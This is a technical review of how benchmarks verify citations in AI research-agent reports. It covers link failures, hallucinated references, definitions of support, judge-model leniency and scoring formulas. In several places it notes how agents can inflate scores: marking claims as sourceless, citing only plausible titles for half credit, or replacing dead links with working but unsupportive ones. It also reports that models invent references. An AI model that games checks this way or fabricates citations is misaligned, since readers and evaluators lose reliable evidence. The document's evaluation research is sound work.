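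*ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead scores faithfulness, the accuracy of citations, separately from groundedness, how much of the report has citations. Research agents tended to score high on faithfulness and low on groundedness. According to Han and colleagues, *ResearcherBench* counts every uncited claim as ungrounded and doesn't search the context for a source. This strict rule may explain some of the low groundedness, since many claims in DEER's reports relied on a citation in another sentence.

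The choice between types B and F also affects the score. A type B claim fails if the inherited source doesn't support it. A type F claim doesn't count in DEER's main support score, which covers only types A to C, although it lowers a separate coverage score. A model that readily labels claims as sourceless will therefore make the report look better supported.

A checker could avoid much of this dispute by reporting separate results for claims with their own citation and claims with an inherited one.

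### Where the source text comes from

Most checkers download the cited page when they run. DEER does this through Jina, a service that converts web pages into plain text. The agent under test therefore has no influence on what the judge reads, but the judge sees the page as it is on the day of the check. If a report cites a statistics office for an unemployment rate of 4.1% and the office later updates the page to 4.3%, the judge will mark a correct citation as contradicted. The judge can also accept a claim that the page didn't support when the agent wrote the report, if someone has since added the fact.

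In ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues examined, each system supplies excerpts from its sources along with its report, and the judge reads those excerpts. This works for paywalled papers and avoids failed downloads, but it also lets through any excerpt that the system misquoted, invented or cut off too early. In the drug trial example, an excerpt that ended at "the drug halved relapses" would support the claim that the drug works in general, although the rest of the sentence limits the result to patients under 40.

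Sometimes a system supplies only the title of a source, and the judge can award half credit for it. Hwang and colleagues explain that the two plain language models in the benchmark often did this, and that copyright may keep a research agent from accessing the text. But a title such as "Effects of a new drug on relapse in adults" fits equally well with the claim that the drug works and the claim that it doesn't, so half credit mostly rewards matching the topic. A system that supplied only apt titles could score up to 50% without showing any evidence, and the rule doesn't require the papers to exist.

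The annotators in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* worked a step further from the original sources, comparing the report's sentences with a plan and short research notes that other parts of the same system had written. This can show whether the part that wrote the report was faithful to the notes, but it doesn't catch errors that were already in the notes.

The third option is to store a copy of each page, which protects against later changes and lets others repeat the check. Wu and colleagues keep the sources that their verifier retrieved, along with logs of failed attempts, so that others can review the judgments. But these copies date from the check. A copy from when the agent read the page would be better evidence, but usually only the agent's operator has one, so the check again depends on trusting the operator. A stored copy also preserves any errors from converting the page to text.

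### Pages the checker can't read

Any method that downloads pages will fail on some of them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers and reports from ten systems, which Du and colleagues had collected for *DeepResearch Bench*. They called a link non-resolving if it returned an error or didn't connect. They then looked up each such link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they classed the link as stale, meaning that the page once existed. If not, they classed it as hallucinated. Five of the ten systems are shown here:

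| System | Links tested | Non-resolving | No archived copy | Archived copy exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

Across all ten systems, 5 to 18% of links did not resolve and 3 to 13% had no archived copy. Some of the stale pages may have disappeared after the reports were written but before the test. The archive doesn't cover the whole web, so a real page that it never saved counts as hallucinated. This casts doubt on Rao and colleagues' description of their figures for hallucinated links as a lower bound.

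These figures don't count error 403, "forbidden", as a failure. Pages that block automated visitors usually return this error. In a second test, with 168,021 links from three newer models, 6.6 to 17.0% of links returned it, and most of those led to academic publishers. Rao and colleagues then opened a sample of problem links in a real browser. Of the 383 that had returned error 403, 99.7% belonged to working sites, so it was reasonable not to count them as dead.

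A citation checker, however, has to read the page. Only 15.9% of those 383 links showed their real content in the browser, and 83.8% led to a paywall or another barrier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of links returning error 403, at 17.0%, and another 9.4% of its links did not resolve. If its 403 pages were typical of those 383, a checker would have been unable to read nearly a quarter of its sources.

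How a study treats links to a single website can change the result. Links to Reddit, which limits automated requests, made up 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations. Rao and colleagues counted these links as working after spot checks, which gave GPT-5.1 a non-resolving rate of 8.5%. Counting them all as dead would have raised the rate to 26.7%.

Onweller and colleagues found fewer failed links, even though they counted blocked pages, paywalls and timeouts as failures. For the 11 commercial models they tested, between 94.1% and 100% of links worked, and GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159. Their download tool could load pages built with JavaScript, which may have helped. Rao and colleagues had also told the models in their second test to cite academic sources, and academic publishers often block automated requests. A failure rate therefore depends on the download tool and the type of source as well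 as on the agent.

Some failures produce no error message. A PDF stores the positions of characters but often not the rows and columns, so text extraction can separate a number from its label. The judge may then reject a correct figure or approve one that belongs to a different row. Wu and colleagues tell their verifier not to trust tables and formulas from PDFs until it has verified them. A paywalled article can cause a similar problem if the page shows only the abstract, which may confirm the main finding but not the details.

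### How to score an unreadable page

The human check in DEER shows how much this decision matters. Two evaluators looked up the sources of 100 claims and labelled 82 claims as supported and 5 as not supported. The remaining 13 were presumably labelled "error", the only other label in their instructions, which was for sources they couldn't access or process. Counting errors as failures gives a support rate of 82%, while leaving them out gives 94% (82 of 87). The true rate could be anywhere from 82%, if none of the 13 sources supports its claim, to 95%, if all of them do.

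The decision can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each make 100 cited claims. Agent X mostly cites journals, many of them paywalled, and agent Y mostly cites open websites.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 72 | 80 |
| Not supported | 8 | 18 |
| Unreadable | 20 | 2 |
| Score if unreadable counts as unsupported | 72% | 80% |
| Score if unreadable is left out | 90% | 82% |

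If a checker counts a claim as unsupported whenever it can't read the cited page, it penalizes an agent for citing paywalled journals. But if it leaves those claims out of the score, the agent isn't penalized for inventing links, because those can't be read either.

DEER's main support score divides the supported claims by all claims of types A to C, so an unreadable page lowers it. The page also lowers a separate score, the share of sources that DEER could retrieve. Wu and colleagues tell their verifier not to treat a failure to obtain a page as a contradiction, and they provide a separate label for insufficient material. Onweller and colleagues score the fact check 0 whenever the retrieved text lacks the fact, so a page that didn't load presumably fails both this check and the link test.

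The fairest approach is to treat the causes differently. A link to a page that never existed is a fault in the report and should count as a failure. Blocked pages should be counted separately, with their share published next to the score so that readers can work out the range of possible scores, as in the DEER example.

Agents can also prevent some of these failures. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of links that didn't resolve had ranged from 4.9% to 16.0%, and it fell below 1% for all three models. Between 10% and 20% of links still returned an unclear result, mostly because of blocking. The tool also tests only whether a page exists, so a model could replace a dead link with a working one that doesn't support the claim.

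### Invented references

Many reports cite papers by author and title, without a link. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models invent such references by asking 13 models for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Turning on web search made no consistent difference. These rates don't carry over to research reports, because asking for 10 to 30 references on a broad topic encourages models to invent them, while a research agent normally cites pages it has opened. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

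The same study tested whether models can spot bad references. Each model judged 100 references from published papers, half of them valid. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The models recognised 30% of the valid references and 46% of the invalid ones. ERNIE, from Baidu, scored highest at 56%, but only because it called nearly everything invalid, including all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones. GPT-5 scored 36% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 27%.

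Xu and colleagues had turned on web search for this test as well, so the models weren't working entirely from memory. The results are also strangely low, since reversing all of Claude's answers would have given 73%. This suggests that something about the test misled the models or that unusable answers counted as wrong. The invalid references were hard cases too, because they had already got past the reviewers of the papers they came from. Still, the results give no reason to trust a judge model that says a reference looks genuine. Rao and colleagues cite similar evidence from *CiteAudit*, a benchmark of real and fake references, on which the F1 of a newer model, GPT-5.2, fell from 96% on generated test cases to 33% on real ones.

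Looking up references works better. CiteVerifier, a program built by Xu and colleagues, extracts each reference's title and searches for it in DBLP, Google Scholar and then the wider web. It accepts the reference if the closest title it finds is more than 90% similar, measured by how many letters would have to change to make the titles match. Manual checks of 400 accepted and 400 rejected references, all generated by the 13 models, found no wrong acceptances and eight wrong rejections.

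The program did much worse on published papers. Among 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers, it flagged 2,530 as suspicious. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them and confirmed only 739 as invalid. Another 1,301 were valid, and 490 were websites and other non-academic sources. Most of the program's rejections of the models' references were correct because about half of those references were invalid. Almost all references in published papers are real, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. As research agents get better at citing real papers, checkers will increasingly need a person to confirm what they flag.

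## Deciding whether a source supports a claim

Once the checker has a claim and the text of its source, the judge model decides whether the source supports the claim. The verdict depends on how the prompt defines support, which labels the model may return, and whether the model reads a claim's sources one at a time or together.

### What counts as support

A source supports a claim if a reader who understood the source, and had no other evidence on the subject, would accept the sentence "According to this source, [claim]." A claim fails if any detail is wrong. The reader may use general knowledge, such as the fact that Lyon is in France, to understand the source, but may not fill gaps in the evidence from memory.

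Rashkin and colleagues proposed this test, and later prompts contain versions of it. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) suggests nearly the same sentence to its judge model. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tells its judge model to accept anything it can find in a web page or reasonably infer from the page, and to pay attention to times, places, people and quantities.

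A source on the right topic may not support the claim. Wu and colleagues found an example in a report by Google's Gemini agent on removing alcohol from wine. The report described equipment called a spinning cone column, including its operating temperatures and complete recovery of the aroma, but cited a study of GoLo, a different technology with no moving parts and other operating conditions. The study and the claim share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so a judge that relied on similarity would probably have approved the citation.

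Support also differs from truth, since a source can support a false claim or lack the evidence for a true one.

Support differs from logical entailment in two ways. First, a source can support a claim that follows from it only with the help of common knowledge. If a source reports that a company moved its head office from Lyon to Madrid in 2015, a reader will accept that the company once had its head office in France, although this follows only if we add that Lyon is in France. Second, a reader has to be able to confirm the claim by reading the source. A table of 5,000 household incomes entails their median, but nobody could confirm the median by reading the table. A checker therefore needs a limit on how much work the reader has to do. A reasonable limit is a calculation that takes a minute with figures that are easy to find in the source.

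### Testing the definition

Five invented cases show what the definition demands.

| Case | What the source contains | Claim in the report | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | Unemployment was 12.4% in 2023 | Unemployment was 14.2% in 2023 | No |
| Dropped condition | The drug halved relapses in patients under 40 | The drug halved relapses | No |
| Correlation reported as a cause | Adults who ate more fish had lower rates of depression | Eating fish lowers the risk of depression | No |
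| Quotation | "The scheme has cut burglary by a fifth," the minister said | The scheme has cut burglary by a fifth | No |
| Arithmetic | The population was 4.0 million in 2010 and 5.0 million in 2020 | The population grew by 25% between 2010 and 2020 | Yes |

**Changed numbers** are easy to check except for rounding. A source that gives 12.4% supports both "about 12%" and "more than 10%". The judge also has to check that the date and unit match, because attaching the right figure to the wrong year makes the claim false.

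**Dropped conditions** are harder to notice because every word of the claim appears in the source. A claim also fails if it adds a condition that the source lacks. If a trial found that a drug halved relapses among adults in general, it didn't show the same effect in adults under 40, since the effect may vary with age. Results obtained under different conditions usually don't contradict each other, though. Wu and colleagues tell their verifier to preserve every condition, date and denominator, but not to treat results from different operating conditions as conflicting.

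**For causal claims**, the judge has to go by what the source asserts, not by what its data could justify. If the survey of fish eaters reports only an association, it doesn't support the claim that fish protects against depression. If the survey states that fish protects against depression, it does support the claim, however weak the study is. The study's weakness bears on whether the claim is true.

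A quotation supports a claim about what someone said, but it supports the content of what they said only if the source endorses it. A review article that states "Smith showed that the vaccine is safe" endorses Smith's finding, while a newspaper that quotes a minister usually doesn't endorse what the minister said. The newspaper would therefore support "The minister said that the scheme had cut burglary by a fifth", but usually not "The scheme cut burglary by a fifth". Research agents read a lot of news and many press releases, so they probably often cite a quotation as support for content that the source doesn't endorse.

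**Arithmetic** requires the judge to calculate. The increase is 1.0 million on a base of 4.0 million, which is 25%. Dividing by the later population instead would give 20%, and a judge that didn't do the calculation might approve that figure in a report because it looks plausible. A prompt can make this mistake more likely if it leaves no room to write out the calculation, as when Thakur and colleagues told their judge to return only a label.

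### Which labels the judge can return

*DeepResearch Bench*, in the version Du and colleagues describe, has the judge return "support" if the page provides sufficient evidence for the statement and "not support" otherwise. Having only two labels makes the score easy to calculate, but "not support" doesn't distinguish between a page that proves half of the statement, one that never mentions it and one that contradicts it.

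In DeepResearch-ReportEval, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, the judge gives 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support. Pages that contradict the statement get the same label as pages that don't mention it. The prompt also defines partial support very broadly. It includes pages with some relevant information but not enough to confirm or deny the statement, and pages where the information is ambiguous, so a page that merely covers the same topic could qualify.

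The treatment of partial support can decide which agent comes out best. Fan and colleagues tested four agents on 100 questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, and published the share of claim-source pairs with full support and the average of the three values. The average equals the share with full support minus the share with no support, so the other two shares follow from the published figures:

| Agent | Full support | Partial support | No support |
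|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% |

If a benchmark with two labels counted partial support as a failure, OpenAI's agent would rank first and Gemini's last. Counting it as a success would swap them, with Gemini's agent at 91% and OpenAI's at 78%. A prompt that asks only for "sufficient evidence" leaves this choice to the judge model.

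Splitting a report into atomic claims reduces the need for a partial label, because a sentence that joins two facts becomes two claims, each with its own verdict. But a single claim can still be only partly supported. For example, a report may say "The drug halved relapses" when the source supports only a narrower version with an age condition. Half credit would be generous here, since a patient over 40 would need to know about that condition. A checker that uses a partial label should therefore have the judge write down what is missing.

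CompareDR, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, gives each claim it checks two verdicts. The citation verdict rests only on the sources cited in the report and can be "supported", "partial", "contradicted", "insufficient material" or "not cited". The factual verdict may also draw on pages that the verifier finds through its own search. Once the verifier runs that search, it can't change the citation verdict, so a good source it finds itself can't make up for a bad citation. The verifier must also point to specific evidence for any verdict of "supported", "partial" or "contradicted", and may not rely on search snippets or its own memory.

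Suppose a report claims that the city of Velmar closed its tramway because buses were cheaper to run, and cites a newspaper article that reports the closure but gives no reason. The article doesn't support the claim. If a search turns up council minutes that compare the costs and give them as the reason, the claim is supported and the author only needs to change the link. If the minutes give a fatal accident as the reason instead, the author has to change the claim. A single verdict covering both the citation and the fact wouldn't distinguish these two cases.

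When CompareDR can't obtain a page, it labels the page "insufficient material" rather than counting it as a contradiction. But that label is also the only one that fits a page that the verifier read and found silent on the claim. Wu and colleagues' own audit found that inaccessible sources had still lowered some scores, and it also found errors from mismatched publication years. They tested their evaluator mainly on preferences between whole reports. It agreed with a human reviewer about which of two reports had the better evidence in 58.75% of 80 pairs, its lowest agreement on any of the five dimensions. That figure doesn't measure the accuracy of individual verdicts.

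Five labels would distinguish the important cases: supported, partly supported, contradicted, not mentioned and unreadable. It is better to record all five and merge some later if a simpler score is needed, because splitting a merged label would mean repeating the check.

### When a claim needs two sources

Suppose a report claims that Velmar's town hall cost twice its budget, and cites two documents. The council minutes give a budget of 3 million crowns, and an audit gives a final cost of 6 million. Neither document is enough alone, because the minutes don't include the final cost and the audit doesn't include the budget. If the checker tests the claim against each source separately, both citations fail and the claim scores zero, even though the two sources together fully support it.

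Several sources jointly support a claim if someone who read all of them would accept it. Better splitting solves the problem when a sentence only lists facts, but the town hall claim depends on the relation between two figures. Comparisons, totals, trends and conclusions from several studies also depend on how facts relate, and they are much of the reason people commission research reports.

*DeepResearch Bench* and Fan and colleagues both judge each pair separately. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) criticises this practice. It introduces DualGraph, a research agent that keeps an outline of its report and a separate network of the concepts it has found and the relations between them, then searches for missing links in that network. With GPT-5, adding the network raised the number of supported citations per report from 66.06 to 79.65 but lowered the share of citations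 that were supported from 61.15% to 57.55%. With GPT-4.1, the share fell from 59.96% to 56.23%.

Shi and colleagues argue that the share fell because DualGraph combines sources more often, and checking one citation at a time underestimates the support for claims that rest on several. To test this, they sampled 20 cases and had the judge read all of a claim's citations together. The judge then found 90.51% of claims supported with the network and 90.41% without it, so the drop disappeared.

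The criticism of the method is right, but the new figures are weaker evidence than they look. Shi and colleagues don't give the single-citation results for the same 20 cases, so part of the rise from about 60% to 90% could come from the choice of cases. They also don't state which underlying model wrote the reports. And 20 cases may be too few to reveal a difference of three or four points.

A more serious problem is that judging sources together also hides useless citations. For example, a claim may have three citations, one that proves it and two that are irrelevant. Judging each citation separately gives a score of 33%, because only one passes, while judging them together gives 100%, even though that one source was enough to prove the claim. To show that joint support explains the difference, Shi and colleagues would have to count the claims that pass with all their sources together but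 not with any single source.

They also point out that DualGraph did better with the network on *DeepResearch Bench II*, which replaced the citation check with a measure of how many relevant facts a report contains. The score on that measure rose from 32.18 to 34.21, which suggests that the network helps the agent find information, but the measure doesn't test whether the citations support the claims.

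Judging sources together may also be less accurate. Thakur and colleagues tried giving GPT-4o several passages at once and had the impression that it did better with one at a time, though they report no figures. A checker can get most of the benefit of both methods by judging each source alone first and reading the sources together only if none of them fully supports the claim. It can then test whether a citation in the group contributes anything by removing it and seeing whether the rest still support the claim. However, the judge must not supply a missing link itself. In their prompt, Wu and colleagues allow joint evidence but forbid inferring missing premises. If the audit had covered both the town hall and the square in front of it, the two documents would no longer prove the claim.

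ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues studied, avoids the worst of the problem by having its judge decide both whether a claim's citations together fully support it and which of them support it at least in part. The minutes and the audit would both count as good citations, and the town hall claim would count as fully supported.

### From trained checkers to general-purpose judges

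Early citation checks used small models trained for this one task, such as the entailment model in ALCE. MiniCheck, a later model of this kind from 2024, was trained on synthetic examples generated with GPT-4. In the paper that introduced it, MiniCheck came close to GPT-4's accuracy at a small fraction of the cost. It returns only a verdict of supported or unsupported.

Later benchmarks for research reports use general-purpose models that follow a written prompt. Du and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash, Fan and colleagues use GPT-4o, and Wu and colleagues use a fast version of DeepSeek's V4.1 model for verification. These models cost more per claim than MiniCheck, but a researcher can change the definition of support or add a label by editing the prompt, while a trained checker would need new training examples for either change.

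The largest comparison of such a judge with people comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. In one of its 2024 tracks, systems answered questions and cited passages from a fixed collection of 113.5 million web passages. Thakur and colleagues, who were among the track's organisers, compared human and GPT-4o verdicts on 45 sets of answers to 36 questions. The US standards agency NIST trained and paid the human judges. They and GPT-4o labelled each sentence as having full, partial or no support from the first passage it cited. The budget didn't cover checking the other passages, so this comparison can't show how well either would judge whether several passages together support a sentence.

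For 22 of the questions, the human judges worked from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it.

| Label | Human, from scratch | GPT-4o on the same pairs | Human, after seeing GPT-4o's label | GPT-4o on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 31.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% | 30.7% | 19.0% |
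| Pairs judged | 6,742 | 6,742 | 4,165 | 4,165 |

People who worked from scratch chose the same label as GPT-4o in 56% of cases. Random labeling at the rates in the table would have produced about 34% agreement. Agreement was higher, at 72%, when people saw GPT-4o's label first, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because people tend to stay close to a suggestion. In both conditions, GPT-4o was more lenient than people and chose "no support" far less often.

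Thakur and colleagues then had another person re-judge 537 randomly sampled pairs to find out whether GPT-4o or the original human judges were wrong when their labels differed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The new judge's kappa was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the original human judges. In one example, a sentence stated that Taylor Swift's understanding of relationships had evolved and made her less naive. The cited passage contains a quotation that she is "way less naive" now. The human judge chose "no support", but GPT-4o chose "partial support", which is the better label.

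A kappa of 0.27 with a single person doesn't establish Thakur and colleagues' conclusion that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. It does suggest that the human labels contained many errors, so a model that disagrees with a person isn't necessarily wrong. People also have trouble with harder material, as the specialists in *DeepFact* did.

GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels better when used to rank whole systems than on single verdicts. The rankings of the 45 sets of answers by human and GPT-4o labels had a Kendall's tau correlation above 0.79, where 1 means an identical order. A lenient judge can still rank systems correctly if it is about equally lenient with all of them.

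### The Allen Institute study

Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested the judge used in ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark with 100 computer science test questions from real users. The judge scores research reports partly on how well their citations support their claims. In a first attempt to validate these scores, experts chose which claims to check. The judge model had often assessed other claims, so a difference in scores didn't necessarily mean that it and the experts disagreed about whether a source supported a claim.

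In a follow-up, people and the model judged the same claims. Fifteen researchers in AI and language processing assessed 80 claims, each with its citations and the excerpts that the research agent had supplied. They were asked to mark a claim as fully supported only if the sources backed every aspect of it, and to judge whether each citation supported the claim. They could skip items outside their expertise, but Hwang and colleagues discouraged this so that the sample wouldn't shift towards easy claims.

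The researchers agreed with the model on 69% of verdicts about full support and on 75% of verdicts about single citations. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the model had approved a claim that the researcher had not.

This leniency raises a score substantially. The model and the researchers disagreed on 31% of the 80 claims, or about 25. The model was more lenient on about 21 of these and the researcher on about 4, so the model approved around 17 more claims than the researchers did, or 21% of the sample. If the model rated 80% of claims as fully supported, the researchers' figure would have been closer to 59%. A score can be corrected for a known bias like this, but 80 claims give only a rough estimate of its size.

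Much of the disagreement was over claims from Elicit, a research assistant for scientific papers. The researchers often found these claims confusing. Without them, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81% on single citations. Hwang and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement came from unclear claims rather than a basic difference in how people and models judge support. This is plausible, though Elicit may not be the only cause of the confusion. Hwang and colleagues had converted all the reports to a common format for the ranking part of their study, and they suspect that this affected how people ranked Elicit's. But a checker can't leave out an agent because its claims are hard to read, so the fairer figures for a mixed set of reports are the ones that include Elicit, 69% on full support and 75% on single citations.

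Hwang and colleagues don't report how often two researchers agreed on these claims. If two researchers would also have agreed on only about 70%, the model would agree with researchers as often as they agree with each other. Its errors would still matter because most go in one direction, so they don't cancel out.

### Deeper expertise

The first part of the study, in which experts picked their own claims, also tested whether the expert's familiarity with the subject matters. In the "near-expert" setting, four computer scientists each chose five benchmark questions in or close to their field. In the "deep-expert" setting, five experts each wrote five questions on a topic they knew intimately, usually from their own research. Each expert judged the citations in three reports per question. Hwang and colleagues then compared the reports in pairs and checked whether the expert's verdicts and the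 model's favoured the same report.

The expert and the model agreed on 63.3% of pairs for the share of fully supported claims in the near-expert setting, but only 53.3% in the deep-expert setting. Their agreement on the share of good citations hardly changed, at 50.0% and 50.7%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature well have more specific expectations of how extensively a claim should be supported. A specialist may notice, for example, that a cited experiment used a smaller dataset than the claim implies.

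The ten-point drop is suggestive at best. It rests on 60 pairs of reports in one setting and 75 in the other, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The settings also used different questions and some different experts. In the deep-expert setting, another agent, Falcon, replaced Elicit, which if anything should have raised agreement. If the effect is real, a judge model evaluates reports more like a well-informed general reader than a specialist, and its approval means less in fields where small qualifications matter.

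### Why the reported agreement varies

Du and colleagues report much higher agreement than the Allen Institute study. On 100 statement-link pairs from *DeepResearch Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with 96% of human "support" verdicts and 92% of "not support" verdicts. Yet Hwang and colleagues used the same model as their judge.

The definition of support probably explains part of the gap. Du and colleagues asked for sufficient evidence, while the researchers at the Allen Institute had to confirm every aspect of a claim. Technical claims about computer science may also be harder to judge than statements from general web pages. The 92% figure may rest on very few examples. If about a fifth of the sampled pairs were unsupported, as in the agents' reports overall, the figure reflects one or two errors in about 20 pairs, which is too few to tell whether the judge is lenient.

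Fan and colleagues compared average scores for whole reports, so their test is weaker evidence about single verdicts. The averages from three experts and from GPT-4o differed by 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. They had adjusted their prompts until GPT-4o's scores for those same 120 reports matched the experts' well, so agreement on new reports would probably be lower.

Changing the judge can change the results even when the benchmark stays the same. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rescore the commercial agents' reports from *DeepResearch Bench*. The share of citations that passed fell from 90% to 76% for Perplexity's agent, from 81% to 72% for Gemini's and from 78% to 73% for OpenAI's. This moved OpenAI's agent ahead of Gemini's. Stricter verdicts can't be the only cause, because the number of supported citations per Gemini report fell by about half, from 111 to 53. GPT-4.1 must also have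 extracted fewer statements, or some of the pages had become unavailable. Citation scores are therefore comparable only if the same judge, with the same prompt, produced them at about the same time.

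## Turning verdicts into scores

After the judge model returns its verdicts, the checker turns them into a score so that people can compare reports and agents. Benchmarks use different formulas, so the same verdicts can produce a score of 60%, 75% or 80%.

### Five scores for one report

Five counts are enough to calculate the common scores:

- N, the number of claims in the report
- C, the number of claims with at least one citation
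- S, the number of claims that their citations, read together, fully support
- P, the number of claim-citation pairs
- G, the number of pairs in which the source supports the claim

Take a report with ten claims. Eight of them have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claims. So N is 10, C and P are 8, and S and G are 6.

| Score | Formula | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
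| Citation precision | G / P | What share of the citations support their claims? | 75% |
| Citation coverage | C / N | What share of the claims have a citation? | 80% |
| Citation recall | S / N | What share of the claims do their own citations fully support? | 60% |
| Supported share of all claims | Claims accepted as supported / N | What share of the claims have support that the checker accepts? | 60% |
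| Supported citations | G | How many citations support their claims? | 6 |

Here recall equals precision times coverage (75% × 80% = 60%) because every cited claim has exactly one citation. A report could also reach 60% recall by citing every claim but getting 40% of the citations wrong, or by citing only six of ten claims, all correctly.

Citation recall and the supported share of all claims are often equal. They differ when the checker accepts support from outside a claim's own citations. *Thomson* (2026), which describes how to train a language model for research and other tasks, uses a second judge model to check whether each uncited claim follows from claims that have already passed. If one of the two uncited claims in the example followed from the six supported ones, the supported share would rise to 70% while citation recall stayed at 60%.

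Some checkers also leave out claims that don't need a citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* samples up to ten sentences per agent from each test case and uses a model to filter out those that don't need a citation. If one of the two uncited claims in the example were common knowledge, the score would be six out of nine, or 67%. Leaving out such claims is fairer to a report that doesn't cite the obvious, but the score then depends on how well the model filters the sentences.

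At the other extreme, some benchmarks don't check uncited claims at all. *DeepResearchEval* lists this among the main weaknesses of existing tests. Such a benchmark would give the example report 75% even if the uncited claims were its main conclusions. The extraction prompt in *DeepResearchGym* (2025), a test environment for research agents, keeps uncited claims and gives them an empty list of sources. But it ignores citations without a web address, so a claim that cites a printed book would count as uncited.

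### One name, several meanings

Different papers use similar names for different scores. Xu and colleagues use "groundedness" to mean citation coverage in ResearcherBench, which tests agents on 65 questions about AI research. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, a study of how well agents revise their reports, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use "claim groundedness" to mean the share of all claims that are supported. The example report would have a groundedness of 80% by the first definition and 60% by the second.

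"Citation accuracy" is also ambiguous. In DeepResearch Bench it means citation precision, where higher is better, but *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a count of citation errors, where lower is better.

| Source | Name | Meaning | Example report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Citation accuracy | Citation precision | 75% |
| Fan and colleagues | Strong support rate | Citation precision | 75% |
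| Wang and colleagues | Citation accuracy | Number of citation errors | 2 errors |
| Xu and colleagues | Groundedness | Citation coverage | 80% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claim groundedness | Supported share of all claims | 60% |

The choice of denominator makes a large difference. Chen and colleagues tested several agents on three sets of questions. On one set, the cited sources supported 63.6% of the cited claims in first drafts from OpenAI's agent and 64.7% in those from DR Tulu, an open-source agent. Supported claims made up 28.8% of all claims in OpenAI's drafts and 46.3% in DR Tulu's. The two agents' citations were about equally reliable, but OpenAI's agent left far more of its claims uncited.

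Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern of reliable citations and low coverage, which they called paradoxical. The two can occur together because an agent that cites only the claims for which it has a clear source will have high precision and low coverage. They also found that high coverage didn't necessarily come with better insight.

### Averaging reports or pooling claims

A benchmark has to give each agent one score across many reports. It can score each report and average the results, or pool the claims from all the reports and calculate a single score.

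Suppose an agent writes two reports. The short one has two citations, and both support their claims. The long one has 100 citations, and 60 support their claims. Averaging the two reports' scores gives 80%, but pooling all the citations gives 62 out of 102, or 61%. The average describes a typical report, and the pooled figure describes a typical citation. An agent that writes short reports on easy questions and long ones on hard questions will therefore score higher if the benchmark averages reports than if it pools citations.

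The two methods also treat reports without citations differently. Adding a third report with no citations doesn't change the pooled precision. Averaging the reports' precision scores requires a score for that report, and if that score is zero, the average falls from 80% to 53%.

In DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues compute citation precision for each task, scoring a report zero if it has no cited statements, and then average the scores. They also give the average number of supported citations per task. Dividing this number by the average precision gives only a rough estimate of how many cited statements an agent makes per report, because the precision is an average of per-task scores and not a ratio of totals.

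### DeepResearch Bench's FACT scores

Du and colleagues call their citation check FACT, short for Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness. "Abundance" is the number of supported citations per report. FACT removes duplicates only if they cite the same link, so a fact that a report repeats with a different link counts twice.

The original results date from April and May 2025. By the time Du and colleagues presented the benchmark at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, some of the figures had changed:

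| System | Precision, 2025 | Supported citations, 2025 | Precision, ICLR 2026 | Supported citations, ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111 | 78.3% | 165 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 41 | 75.0% | 40 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31 | 82.6% | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32 | 93.7% | 32 |

Both scores are needed to judge a system. In the 2025 results, GPT-4o with web search had higher precision (88.4%) than the research agents from Google and OpenAI, but its reports had fewer than five supported citations each.

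The number of supported citations seems less stable than precision. Gemini's count rose by about half between the two versions of the results, while its precision changed by three percentage points. When Shi and colleagues rescored the original reports with another judge, they counted only 53 supported citations.

Harder tasks lowered precision. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) had experts add requirements for length, scope and format to the benchmark's short prompts, then ran FACT again. Gemini's agent had a precision of 57.1% and 48 supported citations per report, and OpenAI's o3 agent had 66.0% and 77. AFM, an open-source model, would rank first of the three by supported citations, with 84 per report, but its precision was only 23.8%.

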